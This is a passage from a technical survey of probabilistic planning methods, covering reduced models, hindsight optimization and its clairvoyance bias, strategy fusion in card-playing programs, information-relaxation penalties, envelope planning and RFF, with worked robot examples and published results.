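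A *0/1 reduced model* is a simple case in which the selector keeps either one outcome or all of them. The robot could plan with one outcome in the park and with every outcome beside the street. An exception counter, by contrast, may already have run out by the time the robot reaches the street.

Finding the best selector is difficult because a problem with only 100 combinations of state and action has 2¹⁰⁰ possible 0/1 models. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore use a shortcut that adds detail where the agent might otherwise have to replan in a dangerous place.

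### States where it is unsafe to stop and think

Suppose that D(s′) is true if it is unsafe for the agent to deliberate in state s′. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define the negative side effects of a reduced model M′ as

$$NSE(M') = \{\, s' \mid T(s,a,s') > 0,\; D(s') \text{ is true},\; s' \notin \theta'(s,a) \,\}.$$

Negative side effects here are the unsafe states that an action can lead to but that the reduced model omits from that action's outcomes. The term usually covers a much wider range of harms. This definition also depends on whether the robot is prepared for a state, not only on whether the state is dangerous. If the model includes the possibility of sliding into the street, the robot has an instruction for what to do there, and the slide no longer counts as a negative side effect, even though it still puts the robot in the road.

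The slide into the street is an outcome of an action that the robot takes on the sidewalk. If the model omits that outcome, the planner never considers the street, and using the full model there cannot affect the original plan. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore add detail in the states that lead to the risky one.

The choice between the curb and the ramp in the previous section shows the difference. From the street, the ramp costs 50 and the hop costs 110 on average, but ignoring the broken wheel makes the hop appear to cost only 10.

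| Where the model keeps every outcome | Speed | Route from the street | Replans in the street? | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | High | Hop | Yes | 12 |
| Street only | High | Ramp | Yes | 6 |
| Sidewalk only | High | Hop | No | 12 |
| Sidewalk and street | Low | Ramp | No | 3 |

Adding detail only on the sidewalk keeps the robot from having to replan in the road, but its prepared instruction is bad because the plan still treats the hop as safe. Adding detail only in the street leads to a better route and a lower expected cost, but the robot has to work out that route while standing in traffic. Only the model with detail in both places solves both problems. A model selector could choose this model if the user also marked "in the street with a broken wheel" as unsafe, since the street would then be a state that leads to a risky one.

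Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use thirty small sample problems to decide which states lead to an unsafe one. They generate the samples by taking random walks of limited length through the real problem, then solve them and calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each state. The model keeps every outcome in states where this probability is at least 0.25, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere.

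This threshold could exclude some of the slides in the main example, a sidewalk robot. At high speed, the robot has a 19% chance of sliding at some point before the goal with two stretches left, and a 27% chance with three. If the threshold applies to this chance, the model would ignore slides on the last two stretches at high speed and on the last fourteen at low speed. A lower threshold would include them but give the planner more outcomes to consider. The threshold is also the same for a minor hazard and a deadly one.

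### How well the 0/1 model worked

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method in three domains, with 100 trials per problem. In the first, an electric car buys electricity from the grid and sells it back while parked, but its owner may leave early. They based 25 cases on four months of charging records from an American university and tried four sets of rewards. The second domain is the racetrack, with a 0.1 chance of slipping and a 0.2 chance of an error in acceleration. In the third, a boat sails across a grid while the wind changes at random.

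The table shows the average number of times the agent reached a risky state without an instruction. The outcomes in the two-outcome model were chosen greedily. For the sailing problems, the number is the grid size, and the goal is either in the opposite corner or in the middle.

| Problem | Most likely outcome | Two outcomes | 0/1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, average of four | 16.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
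| Racetrack, Square-3 | 20.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Racetrack, Square-4 | 21.9 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| Racetrack, Square-5 | 21.2 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| Racetrack, Ring-3 | 23.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Racetrack, Ring-5 | 26.2 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Racetrack, Ring-6 | 28.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Sailing, 20, corner | 51.4 | 30.3 | 0 |
| Sailing, 40, corner | 13.5 | 16.0 | 9.9 |
| Sailing, 80, corner | 50.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Sailing, 20, middle | 50.1 | 14.8 | 0.1 |
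| Sailing, 40, middle | 9.6 | 33.2 | 1.1 |
| Sailing, 80, middle | 52.9 | 11.6 | 0 |

The 0/1 model beat determinization on every problem and eliminated the side effects in car charging. Its advantage over the two-outcome model was large in sailing but small on the racetrack, where it averaged 6.1 across the six tracks and the two-outcome model averaged 7.0. It did worse than the two-outcome model on Square-3 and clearly worse on Ring-5, possibly because many states fell just below the threshold and their ignored risks added up.

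The two-outcome model was less predictable. On both sailing problems of size 40, it led to more side effects than determinization did.

The 0/1 model's plans also had lower costs, at 0.3% to 17% above the optimum, compared with 9% to 88% for determinization. Their costs were lower than those of the two-outcome model on all problems but one. The 0/1 model took over 70% less planning time than the full model on the racetrack and in sailing, and 21% to 46% less in car charging.

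### Can users name the risky states?

The method requires someone to list the features that make a state unsafe for replanning. In these tests the researchers wrote the lists, and some of the features have little to do with whether replanning is safe. The racetrack and sailing lists both included moving away from the goal. A boat heading the wrong way loses time, but its navigator can usually stop and think. For the parked car, the risk was that the owner might not get enough charge, which does not make it dangerous for the car's computer to replan. The results are better evidence that the method can prepare an agent for the listed states than that people can list the right ones.

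The tests also could not have revealed a missing feature, because the user's list of features both guides the model selector and determines what counts as a side effect. If the user lists the street but forgets the bicycle lane, the model may ignore slides into the lane. A robot that slides there will have to replan among the cyclists, but the count of side effects will stay at zero. In an independent test, other people would judge the places where the robot stopped to replan.

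Some dangers may be impossible to list because the state doesn't record them. For example, a road is much more dangerous when a car is coming, but no state feature can express this if the state leaves out traffic. The user could mark every road as unsafe, but a long list of unsafe states brings the planner closer to using the full model everywhere. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave learning the risky features from sample problems or human demonstrations to future work.

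### Correcting the costs instead

A planner can also leave an outcome out and raise the cost of the action to make up for it. Saisubramanian and colleagues replace the cost of each action with

$$C'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{s' \in \theta'(s,a)} T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s').$$

Adding the expected remaining cost in the reduced model then gives Q\*(s, a), the action's true expected cost. They prove that the agent chooses optimal actions if the goal is still reachable in the reduced model. If the sidewalk robot's cost from the street is 50, the adjusted cost is 6 for high speed and 3 for low speed, so the robot slows down even though its model contains no slides. It still has to replan if it slides into the street, because it has no instruction for that state.

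The formula requires the solution to the full problem, which would make the reduced model unnecessary. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead solve small sample problems, learn how the adjustment depends on state features, and apply the result to the large problem. In most of their sailing problems, combining these estimates with a 0/1 model gave nearly optimal costs and still saved planning time.

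Adjusted costs can be negative if the kept outcome is worse than average. If the model kept only the slide at high speed, the adjusted cost would be 6 − 50 = −44. With negative costs, the agent could appear to reduce its total cost forever by going around a loop.

### Examining the outcomes that could change the decision

Some planners keep the full model but choose which outcomes to examine first. Pineda describes three such planners, all based on RTDP, an algorithm that simulates runs through the problem and updates its cost estimates along the way. RTDP normally selects outcomes according to their probabilities, so it may take a long time to examine a rare one.

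Bounded RTDP keeps a lower and an upper bound on the cost from each state and selects outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the gap between the bounds. If the cost from the street could be anything from 0 to 1,000 and the only other outcome is the goal, the planner examines the street first, although the robot ends up there only one time in ten. Focused RTDP also considers how often the agent is likely to visit a state.

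VPI-RTDP instead estimates how much the policy would improve if the planner knew the exact cost from a state. For the sidewalk robot with one stretch left, low speed is better whenever the cost from the street is above 12.5. If the bounds on that cost are 20 and 60, low speed is better whatever the exact cost is, so the planner has no reason to refine the bounds for this decision. If the bounds are 5 and 60, the exact cost could change which speed is better. Pineda reports that VPI-RTDP significantly outperformed both of the other planners in its developers' tests.

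## Does planning over many sampled futures remove the error?

A planner can draw outcomes at random instead of choosing which ones to keep. *Hindsight optimization* samples many complete futures according to their probabilities, finds the best plan for each one as if that future were known in advance, and averages the results. Kiesel and Ruml, in *Planning Under Temporal Uncertainty Using Hindsight Optimization*, trace the method to scheduling and computer networking. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, applied it to planning with goals and built a planner called FF-Hindsight.

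### Fixing every result in advance

To create a future, the planner rolls all the dice before the agent acts. For each action, in each state and at each time step up to a fixed horizon, it draws one outcome with the real probabilities and records it. This gives a deterministic problem, although the same action may have different results at different times. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, describe the rest of the procedure:

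1. The planner samples a set of futures.
2. For each action available now, and each state the action may lead to, it uses the classical planner FF to find a plan from that state in every future.
3. It averages the results for each of those states, then weights the averages by the probabilities of reaching the states.
4. The agent takes the action with the best total and observes what happens, and the planner starts again with new futures.

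With ten actions, two outcomes each and 20 futures, FF has to find 400 plans for every step the agent takes.

For the climber on the roof, the method correctly rates climbing down alone at 0.6 and getting help at 1. The planner averages over the first action's outcomes before comparing that action with the others, so it has advance knowledge only of how the later actions will turn out.

### Why the estimate is too high

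Let F be a future, and let v(F, π) be 1 if policy π reaches the goal in F and 0 if it doesn't. The true value of a state, its hindsight value and its value under all-outcomes determinization differ only in where the maximum stands:

$$V^* = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_F[v(F,\pi)], \qquad V^{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\max_\pi v(F,\pi)\big], \qquad V^{\text{all}} = \max_F \max_\pi v(F,\pi).$$

For the true value, the agent must pick one policy for all futures. For the hindsight value, it may pick a different policy for each future. For the all-outcomes value, it also picks the future, from all those with positive probability.

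The three values satisfy V\* ≤ V^hind ≤ V^all. In any given future, no policy does better than the best policy for that future, so every policy's average over all futures, including the optimal policy's, is at most V^hind. This gives the first inequality. The second holds because an average is never larger than the largest value. With costs instead of successes, the inequalities are reversed and hindsight underestimates the expected cost.

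The gap between V^hind and V\* is called the *clairvoyance bias*. Suppose a robot can take a side door, which leads to its goal with probability 0.7, or walk on to a junction and turn left or right. Each turn succeeds with probability 0.5, and any failure is final. The junction has a true value of 0.5, so the robot should take the side door.

The hindsight value of the junction is the share of futures in which at least one turn succeeds. That share depends on how the two results go together:

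| Results of turning left and right | Hindsight value | True value | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed or both fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | Side door |
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.5 | Junction |
| Exactly one succeeds | 1 | 0.5 | Junction |

The robot will make only one of the turns, so the full model doesn't specify how their results are related, and in the sampled futures this depends on the sampling method. FF-Hindsight draws a single random number for each time step and uses it for every action. If a number below 0.5 means success for both turns, the estimate is right. If the model lists the outcomes of one turn in the opposite order, exactly one turn succeeds in every future, and the estimate is 1.

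Sampling more futures makes the mistake more likely. If the results are independent, a planner chooses the junction about 64% of the time with 20 futures and about 99% of the time with 1,000. More samples reduce the effect of chance, so the estimates get closer to the hindsight values of 0.75 and 0.7, which are in the wrong order.

A large bias can also be harmless if it affects every choice equally. If the sidewalk robot has ten stretches to cover and each slide adds a cost of 50, driving slowly costs 3 per stretch on average, or 30 in total. In hindsight, the robot drives fast on every later stretch where it would not slide, which lowers the estimate for the nine later stretches to about 1.2 each. The estimated total is then 13.8 if it starts slowly and 16.8 if it starts fast. Both estimates are far too low, but by the same amount, so the robot still correctly chooses to start slowly.

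### When hindsight planning is sure to reach the goal

Yoon and colleagues identified conditions under which the 2008 method is certain to reach the goal, assuming exact hindsight values. Some policy must be certain to succeed within the horizon, and the planner must break ties at random and sample each action's outcome independently for every state and time step.

Suppose that no policy is certain to succeed from a given state in the time left. Every action there then has at least one outcome that leads to another such state. If outcomes are drawn independently, there is a positive probability that every action in every such state has this bad outcome at every step. No plan succeeds in that future, so the hindsight value is below 1. A hindsight value of exactly 1 therefore means that certain success is still possible, and a planner that always picks an action with value 1 keeps it possible.

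Random tie-breaking ensures that the agent also reaches the goal. If the goal is three steps away and the horizon is ten, waiting for a step also has a value of 1, so a planner that always broke the tie by waiting would never move. The successful policy's actions are always among the tied ones, so a planner that picks at random has some fixed chance of following that policy to the goal within each horizon, and eventually it will.

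Triangle tireworld meets the first condition because flats can only delay a car on the outside edge, and the car still arrives within a fixed number of steps. A route without spares has a value below 1 because a flat ends the trip in some futures. The independence condition matters more for the robot at the junction. If exactly one turn succeeds in each future, the junction has a value of 1 and ties with a route that is certain to succeed.

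When no policy is certain to succeed, the planner may wait forever. Suppose an agent can either take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.5 and is otherwise fatal, or wait and take it later. With a horizon of ten steps, gambling now has a value of 0.5. Waiting leaves nine later chances, and at least one of them would succeed in 511 of 512 futures, so the planner assigns waiting a value of 0.998. The horizon moves forward with each step, so the comparison never changes and the agent never gambles. It therefore never reaches the goal, although gambling would have given it a 0.5 chance. A fixed deadline would end the waiting, because waiting has no advantage once only one later chance remains.

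### How FF-Hindsight performed

Yoon, Ruml and colleagues tested FF-Hindsight and an improved version, FF-Hindsight+, with 20 futures and a horizon of 200 steps. The table shows successes in 30 attempts on the problems that Little and Thiebaux designed to defeat replanners. The version of FF-Replan here keeps one outcome per action, and FPG won the 2006 competition.

| Planner | Climber | River crossing | Tireworld, size 1 | Tireworld, size 10 | Tireworld, size 17 |
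|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | 19 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| FPG | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| FF-Hindsight | 30 | 20 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| FF-Hindsight+ | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

FF-Replan succeeded 19 times on the climber problem, close to the 18 successes expected from climbing down alone. Hindsight optimization removed that error. In the large tireworlds, the main problem with its original version was running out of time.

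It had the same weakness on the 2004 competition problems, where it succeeded in 365 of 600 attempts, compared with 414 for FF-Replan and 468 for FF-Hindsight+. Both hindsight planners did much better than FF-Replan where risk mattered. In Tireworld they succeeded 18 times, compared with 7 for FF-Replan, and in Towers of Hanoise they succeeded 17 times, compared with 0. In Exploding Blocksworld they succeeded 28 times, far more than the 15 that Younes and colleagues expected of the best possible policy, so the two tests probably used different versions of that problem.

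The first of three improvements in FF-Hindsight+ is to solve the sampled futures from the current state and evaluate only the actions that begin one of the resulting plans. In some domains this removed 80% to 90% of the actions, but it can also remove the best one. Suppose one action is certain to lead to the goal in two steps, while each of ten others has a 0.5 probability of reaching it in one step and is otherwise fatal. The safe action begins the shortest plan only in a future where all ten others fail, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. With 20 futures, there is a 2% chance that the planner evaluates the safe action.

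The second improvement is to reuse the part of a plan that is the same in every future. In one test, a robot carried ten balls between rooms, and the number of slippery balls varied. FF-Hindsight took 14 minutes for 30 successful attempts regardless of how many were slippery. The new version took almost no time when no balls were slippery, 3 minutes when half were, and 6 minutes when all were.

The last improvement adds one more future, in which the planner may choose the outcome of every action, as in all-outcomes determinization. This raised the number of successes in the 2004 version of Zenotravel from 0 to 30 out of 30.

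On the 2006 problems, FF-Hindsight+ succeeded in 2,435 of 4,050 attempts, or 60%, while the original FF-Hindsight succeeded in 1,626 and FPG in 2,166. The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan, which the 2010 paper left out of its comparison, averaged 77% on the same problems in 2007. FF-Hindsight+ beat it only in the Exploding Blocksworld domain, with 59% against 52%. The computers and time limits differed, but the gap is large. On problems that need little caution, making many careful plans at each step worked less well than making one quick plan.

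### Rare outcomes

FF-Hindsight never succeeded in Zenotravel because the useful outcome of a "complete" step was so unlikely that it did not appear in the samples. Sampling can miss rare dangers in the same way. With 20 futures, an outcome with a probability of 1% is absent from all of them 82% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.1% is absent 98% of the time. The planner would need about 300 futures to have a 95% chance of including the 1% outcome at least once.

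Suppose one of two routes has a 0.1% chance of an accident several steps ahead, and the accident has a cost of 10,000. This adds 10 to the route's expected cost. A planner that samples 20 futures will usually add nothing, and in the rare case that it samples the accident once, it will add 500. Its estimates are right on average, but almost every decision ignores the accident. FF-Hindsight correctly counts rare outcomes of the next action because it considers each possible next state separately. But by the time the accident is one step away, the agent may have no other route.

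The extra future that solved Zenotravel does not help with accidents, because a planner that chooses its own outcomes has no reason to choose a harmful one. *Importance sampling* would help. The planner could include the accident in half of its futures and give each of those a weight of 1/500, which leaves the average unchanged and makes it almost impossible to miss the accident in 20 samples. But someone has to know beforehand what the rare danger is, and Yoon, Ruml and colleagues point out that it is hard to work out from a planning problem which outcomes to favor.

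### Many actions at once, and the loss of caution

FF-Hindsight evaluates actions one by one, which is impractical when the agent can do several things at once. For example, an administrator who can restart any 5 of 40 computers has over 650,000 combinations. *Hindsight Optimization for Probabilistic Planning with Factored Actions* (Issakkimuthu, Fern and colleagues, 2015) instead encodes all the futures in a single integer linear program, a system of linear constraints on yes-or-no variables. Each future has its own copy of every state and action variable at every step. The only constraints that link the futures require the first action to be the same in all of them.

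They compared this planner with Prost, the 2011 competition winner, using 5 futures and up to 180 seconds per step. These are the average rewards on the largest problem in each domain, where higher is better:

| Domain | Hindsight | Prost |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | 9.1 | 0 |
| Computer network | 1,510 | 1,272 |
| Game of Life | 724 | 579 |
| Traffic control | −94 | −116 |
| Elevators | −75 | −72 |

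Issakkimuthu and colleagues designed the Copycat domain to suit hindsight planning. The agent has to match a pattern that changes at random, so a search tree quickly becomes enormous, but no move is dangerous. On the smaller problems in the other domains, Prost often did slightly better than the hindsight planner. With only 1 second per step, the hindsight planner often failed to solve its program in time, and its reward in traffic control fell to −342.

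The planner failed most clearly in Navigation, where a robot crosses a grid by a long safe path or by shorter paths on which any step may destroy it. Once the robot leaves the safe path, it cannot return. In most sampled futures, at least one short path happens to be safe, so a step toward the short paths looks better than a step along the long one. The robot then has to choose among the short paths without knowing which one is safe. The planner scored close to the minimum of −40 whether it used 1 future or 10, and Prost did much better.

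The hindsight value therefore leaves out the benefit of caution. A safe path is worth taking when the agent can't tell which dangers are real, but in a known future it can tell. Issakkimuthu and colleagues note that constraints could also force the futures to share their later decisions. This would restore the original problem, but the program would probably be much harder to solve. A related method, *sample average approximation*, doesn't let the planner solve each future separately. It takes more computation but can converge to the best policy under some conditions.

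A planner can also search the first few decisions with the real probabilities and use hindsight values only for the states beyond them. Those decisions then add no clairvoyance bias. Searching two decisions this way would be enough to give the junction its true value of 0.5.

### Hidden cards and strategy fusion

Bridge programs make the same simplification about the cards they cannot see. They deal the unseen cards at random many times, work out the best play for each deal as if all the cards were face up, and pick the card with the best average result. The uncertainty here is about cards that have already been dealt but are hidden, rather than about future events.

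Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed why programs that plan over sampled deals can't play optimally. One reason is *strategy fusion*, in which the program combines strategies that are each right for one deal, even though a player who can't tell the deals apart has to use the same strategy in all of them.

Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, gives an example from his bridge program. One line of play wins if the opponent on the left holds a certain queen, and another wins if the opponent on the right does. A third line postpones the guess, and a fourth wins wherever the queen is. The program correctly rates the first two at 0.5 and the fourth at 1, but it also rates the third at 1, because the queen's location is known in every sampled deal by the time the guess has to be made. It therefore picks at random between the fourth line, which always wins, and the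 third, which actually wins only half the time.

For the same reason, the program never makes a play to gain information. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, opening the wrong box costs 10, and looking inside first costs 1. Looking reduces the expected cost from 5 to 1. But in each sampled future the planner is given the key's location, so looking only adds 1 to the cost.

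An agent may still learn what it needs by accident. Kiesel and Ruml simulated an office robot that had to fetch an object from one of up to five places. It succeeded in every test because driving to a place also revealed whether the object was there. In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) used hindsight planning to control a simulated navy ship that protected cargo ships from hidden submarines. The ship began to patrol without being programmed to. Over 200 random maps, its average cost was lower than that of ships with fixed or reactive patrol routes, and only a planner that could see the submarines did better.

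*GIB* was a strong player despite its errors. It solved 100 of 180 difficult practice deals, while a rival program solved 33, and it finished twelfth in a 1998 contest against 34 of the world's best card players. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports that, on another set of bridge problems, sampling solved 66% and a method designed to reduce its errors solved over 95%.

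Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, asked why the errors often do little harm. Strategy fusion changes a decision only if the right later move differs between deals and a safer alternative exists elsewhere. The researchers generated thousands of small artificial games and compared sampling with optimal play. Sampling did worst when the last moves often decided the result. It did very well when players quickly learned the hidden facts, because the sampled plans then used those facts only slightly before players would have learned them.

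The card games Skat and Hearts suit sampling because the last move seldom changes the result and every card played reveals something. In Skat, about 15% of games are still undecided with three tricks left, and sampling loses an average of 0.42 tournament points in each of those games. This adds up to 11 points over a tournament of 180 deals, compared with a standard deviation of 778 points from luck alone. Poker reveals nothing until the end. In a three-card version, an opponent who knew the sampling player's strategy could make it lose an average of 0.166 bets per game from a position where optimal play wins 0.056.

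### Charging for advance knowledge

A planner can keep the sampled futures and subtract the benefit of knowing them. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed this idea for operations research in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. They call hindsight an *information relaxation* because it drops the rule that a decision may depend only on what the agent knows at the time. The resulting bound on the true value is often weak, so they add a penalty for using the extra information. The penalty must not, on average, reduce the value of any policy that follows the rule.

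For the robot at the junction, one such penalty is the result of the turn minus its expected value of 0.5. A robot without advance knowledge succeeds half the time, with a penalty of 0.5, and fails half the time, with a penalty of −0.5, so its average penalty is zero. A clairvoyant robot always picks a turn that succeeds if there is one, but success is now worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and failure is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. Every future therefore has a value of 0.5, which is the true value, however the results of the two turns are correlated.

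In longer problems, the penalty adds up the luck at each step. With an estimate V̂ of the value of each state, it is

$$z = \sum_t \Big[\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{s'} T(s_t,a_t,s')\,\hat V(s')\Big].$$

If V̂ is the true value V\*, the penalized hindsight value is exact. To see this, count a success as a final state of value 1 and a failure as one of value 0. Subtracting the penalty from the final value leaves

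$$V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \Big[\sum_{s'} T(s_t,a_t,s')\,V^*(s') - V^*(s_t)\Big].$$

No action has a higher expected value than the state where the agent takes it, so no term in the sum is positive. Advance knowledge therefore cannot raise the total above V\*(s₀), which the best policy reaches.

A planner that knew V\* would not need to sample futures, but a rough estimate of V\* can be enough. If the robot applies only 80% of the right penalty at the junction, a success is worth 0.6 and a failure 0.4. If the results are independent, the hindsight value falls from 0.75 to 0.55. This is still too high, but it is below 0.7, so the robot takes the side door.

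Penalized hindsight can also show how close an existing policy is to optimal. Simulating a policy without advance knowledge gives a value that is, on average, no higher than the true optimum. Yoon and colleagues tried such policy rollouts with FF-Replan. If a policy succeeds 50% of the time and the penalized upper bound is 55%, no other policy can improve on it by more than 5 percentage points. Brown and colleagues obtained tight bounds for an inventory problem with unknown demand and for the pricing of financial options, with relatively little extra computation.

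## How far must a plan extend before leaving it is unlikely?

Hindsight optimization makes many new plans before every action. A planner can instead prepare one policy in advance, starting with a single path to the goal and adding actions for other states the agent may reach along the way. The states for which the policy has an action form its *envelope*. A larger envelope takes longer to plan for, but the agent less often reaches a state for which the policy has no action.

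Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993) developed this method in *Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains* for robots that must start moving by a fixed time. They see a contradiction in planners that assume the world is deterministic while planning, then watch for failures because the world is not deterministic.

### One price for everything outside

Their planner works on a restricted model that contains the states in the envelope E and one extra state, *out*, which represents every other state. Transitions within the envelope keep their real probabilities, and the rest of the probability goes to *out*:

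$$\Pr(\textit{out} \mid s,a) = 1 - \sum_{s' \in E} T(s,a,s').$$

Here the model keeps the risk of leaving the plan, although the planner has not examined where the agent would then end up. A reduced model removes that risk by spreading its probability over the remaining outcomes.

The user sets the cost of being *out*. If the agent can replan after leaving the envelope, Dean and colleagues suggest setting it to the estimated remaining cost plus a penalty for planning time. Suppose the sidewalk robot has one stretch left and its envelope excludes the street. If *out* costs more than 12.5, the planner chooses low speed, which is the right choice when the real cost from the street is 50.

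The weakness is that every departure from the envelope has the same cost, even one that is easy to recover from. Suppose another route crosses a park, where the robot has a 0.3 chance of drifting onto the grass and can get back for a cost of 2. The drift adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the route's true expected cost. If the grass is outside the envelope and *out* costs 50, the planner instead adds 0.3 × 50 = 15 and may avoid a good route.

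### Which states to add first

The planner builds the envelope in rounds:

1. It searches for a path from the start to the goal, trying the most probable outcomes first. The states on this path are the initial envelope.
2. It computes the best policy for the restricted model.
3. It finds the *fringe*, which consists of the states outside the envelope that the policy could lead to in one step.
4. It simulates the policy to estimate how likely the agent is to reach each fringe state, and adds the most likely ones to the envelope.
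5. It returns to step 2, unless the deadline has arrived or the envelope already contains every state.

Because step 2 recomputes the whole policy, adding a state can change the actions on the original path. Dean and colleagues show this with a simulated robot on an office floor with 166 locations and four headings, or 664 states. In most places, moving and turning succeeded with probability 0.8. The floor had a stairwell that the robot could fall into but never leave. The early policy took the shortest path, which went past the stairwell. Once the envelope included the stairwell, the policy went around it to the north. Once it also included the surrounding states, the policy took a longer route on which barriers kept the robot from falling in.

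Adding the stairwell to the envelope mattered because, before that, the planner underestimated the penalty for falling into it by a factor of 250. The penalty for leaving the envelope was 4,000 steps. Each step spent away from the goal carried a penalty of 1, with a discount factor of 0.999999, so the total penalty for staying in the stairwell forever was 1/(1 − 0.999999), or 1,000,000.

Adding the most likely states first can delay such a discovery. Suppose the fringe contains twenty harmless states that the robot reaches with probability 1% each, and a stairwell that it reaches with probability 0.5%. If the planner adds ten states per round, it adds the stairwell in the third round at the earliest. Until then, the estimated cost includes 20 steps for the stairwell instead of the true 5,000.

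To decide how many states to add per round, Dean and colleagues collected 1.6 million data points on how much extensions of different sizes improved the policy and how long they took. The planner picks the size with the best expected improvement per unit of time. In 620 runs, it produced a good policy early and typically came close to the optimum before a standard algorithm had solved the full model. An extension can still make the policy worse, since improvement is expected only on average.

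In *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains*, Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues let the planner keep working while the robot moves, and let it remove states to save time. Removing unlikely states is risky because a good policy makes dangerous states unlikely. If the planner removes the stairwell because the robot never goes near it, the next policy may lead the robot right past it.

Dean and colleagues therefore remove an unlikely state only if its value is worse than the current state's, which is usually true of places the robot has already passed. This rule keeps a hazard near the goal that would cause only a short delay, but it can remove an inescapable stairwell, which has the worst value of all. Their tests of this version had no inescapable states.

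In most cases, the envelope planner needed fewer steps to reach the goal than simpler planners did in a test on 500 variants of the office problem, which combined four sizes with five levels each of noise, danger and time pressure. Planners that followed a single path and replanned when they left it did better than expected, because the robot could usually reverse its last moves, but they fell behind as noise and danger increased. RTDP did badly in dangerous worlds because its simulated robot spent much of its time stuck in traps.

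### RFF: extend until replanning is unlikely

RFF, also known as Robust-FF, stops planning when the chance of leaving the plan is low enough, rather than at a deadline. Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, in *RFF*, describe the version that won the 2008 competition:

1. RFF determinizes the problem by keeping the most probable outcome of each action. (The paper's introduction describes all-outcomes determinization instead.)
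2. The classical planner FF finds a path from the start to a goal, and RFF stores the action for each state on it.
3. RFF applies the real, probabilistic actions and lists the states they may lead to that have no stored action.
4. It simulates the partial policy many times from the start. A run ends at a goal, at a state without an action or at a step limit. The share of runs that end without an action is the estimated probability of failure.
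5. If this estimate is above a threshold ρ, FF finds a path from each uncovered state, RFF adds these paths to the policy, and the process returns to step 3. Otherwise, the policy is ready.

Suppose the sidewalk robot has ten stretches to travel, each with a 0.1 chance of a slide, and every slide takes it to streets its policy does not yet cover. The table shows how the chance of leaving the policy falls with each round of planning.

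| Rounds of planning | Slides the policy can handle | Chance of leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65% |
| 2 | 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.16% |

RFF stops after three rounds with a threshold of 10% and after five with a threshold of 1%. This resembles planning for up to k exceptions, but the probabilities determine k. If the way out of the street instead leads back to a part of the sidewalk that the policy covers, two rounds are enough to handle any number of slides.

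Planning to the goal from every uncovered state often repeats work, because the new path may end with the same steps as an old one. Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues therefore also let FF aim for states that already have an action. One version picks these targets at random, and another picks the ones that simulated runs from the uncovered state reach most often. The new paths can be much shorter, but rejoining an old path may give a worse route than heading straight for the goal.

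A planner can cover an outcome without taking it into account when choosing earlier actions. If getting from the street to the goal costs 50, the robot should drive slowly. RFF's first plan uses high speed because its determinized model contains no slides. RFF then adds a route from the street, which reduces the chance of leaving the policy to zero, but the published procedure never reconsiders the speed, so the expected cost remains 6 rather than 3. With RFF, unlike FF-Replan, the robot doesn't have to plan in the road. The envelope method would also have changed the speed.

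Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues acknowledge that RFF does not handle dead ends. RFF would have the climber on the roof climb down alone, since a safe descent is the most likely outcome. FF finds no path from a fatal fall, so the chance of failure stays at 0.4 however often RFF tries to extend the policy. If the threshold were below 0.4, the algorithm as printed would run forever. This weakness may explain why RFF did no better than the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan in Pineda and Zilberstein's test on Exploding Blocksworld.

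### What a probability threshold leaves out

A threshold applies to a single run, and small risks add up. With a 1% chance of leaving the policy per run, the chance that it happens at least once in 100 independent runs is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

To keep the chance over all 100 runs at 1%, the threshold for each run would have to be about 0.01%. Such a low threshold is hard to verify by simulation, because it takes about 30,000 simulated runs without a failure, compared with about 300 for a threshold of 1%.

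The threshold also doesn't account for the cost of recovering from a departure. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance of leading to an uncovered state where recovery costs 10, and another has a 0.9% chance of leading to one where it costs 10,000. These departures add 0.5 and 90 to the expected cost, respectively. With a threshold of 1%, RFF keeps working on the first policy but accepts the second.

A planner could multiply the probability of reaching each uncovered state by the cost from that state, and extend the policy where the product is largest. It would have to estimate that cost before examining the state, and someone would have to choose a penalty for dead ends. When dead ends cannot always be avoided, a safer policy may also be less efficient. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, object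 that existing criteria give a human operator no direct control over this trade-off.

### Every outcome, but only nearby

RFF follows a few likely paths all the way to the goal, whereas *short-sighted* planning considers every outcome for a limited number of steps. SSiPP, a planner by Trevizan and Veloso, builds a small problem from the states that the agent can reach within t actions. States at the edge become artificial goals, each with an estimate of the remaining cost. The planner solves this problem with the real probabilities, the agent acts until it reaches the edge, and the planner builds a new problem from there. Each plan therefore covers the agent's next t actions, whatever happens.

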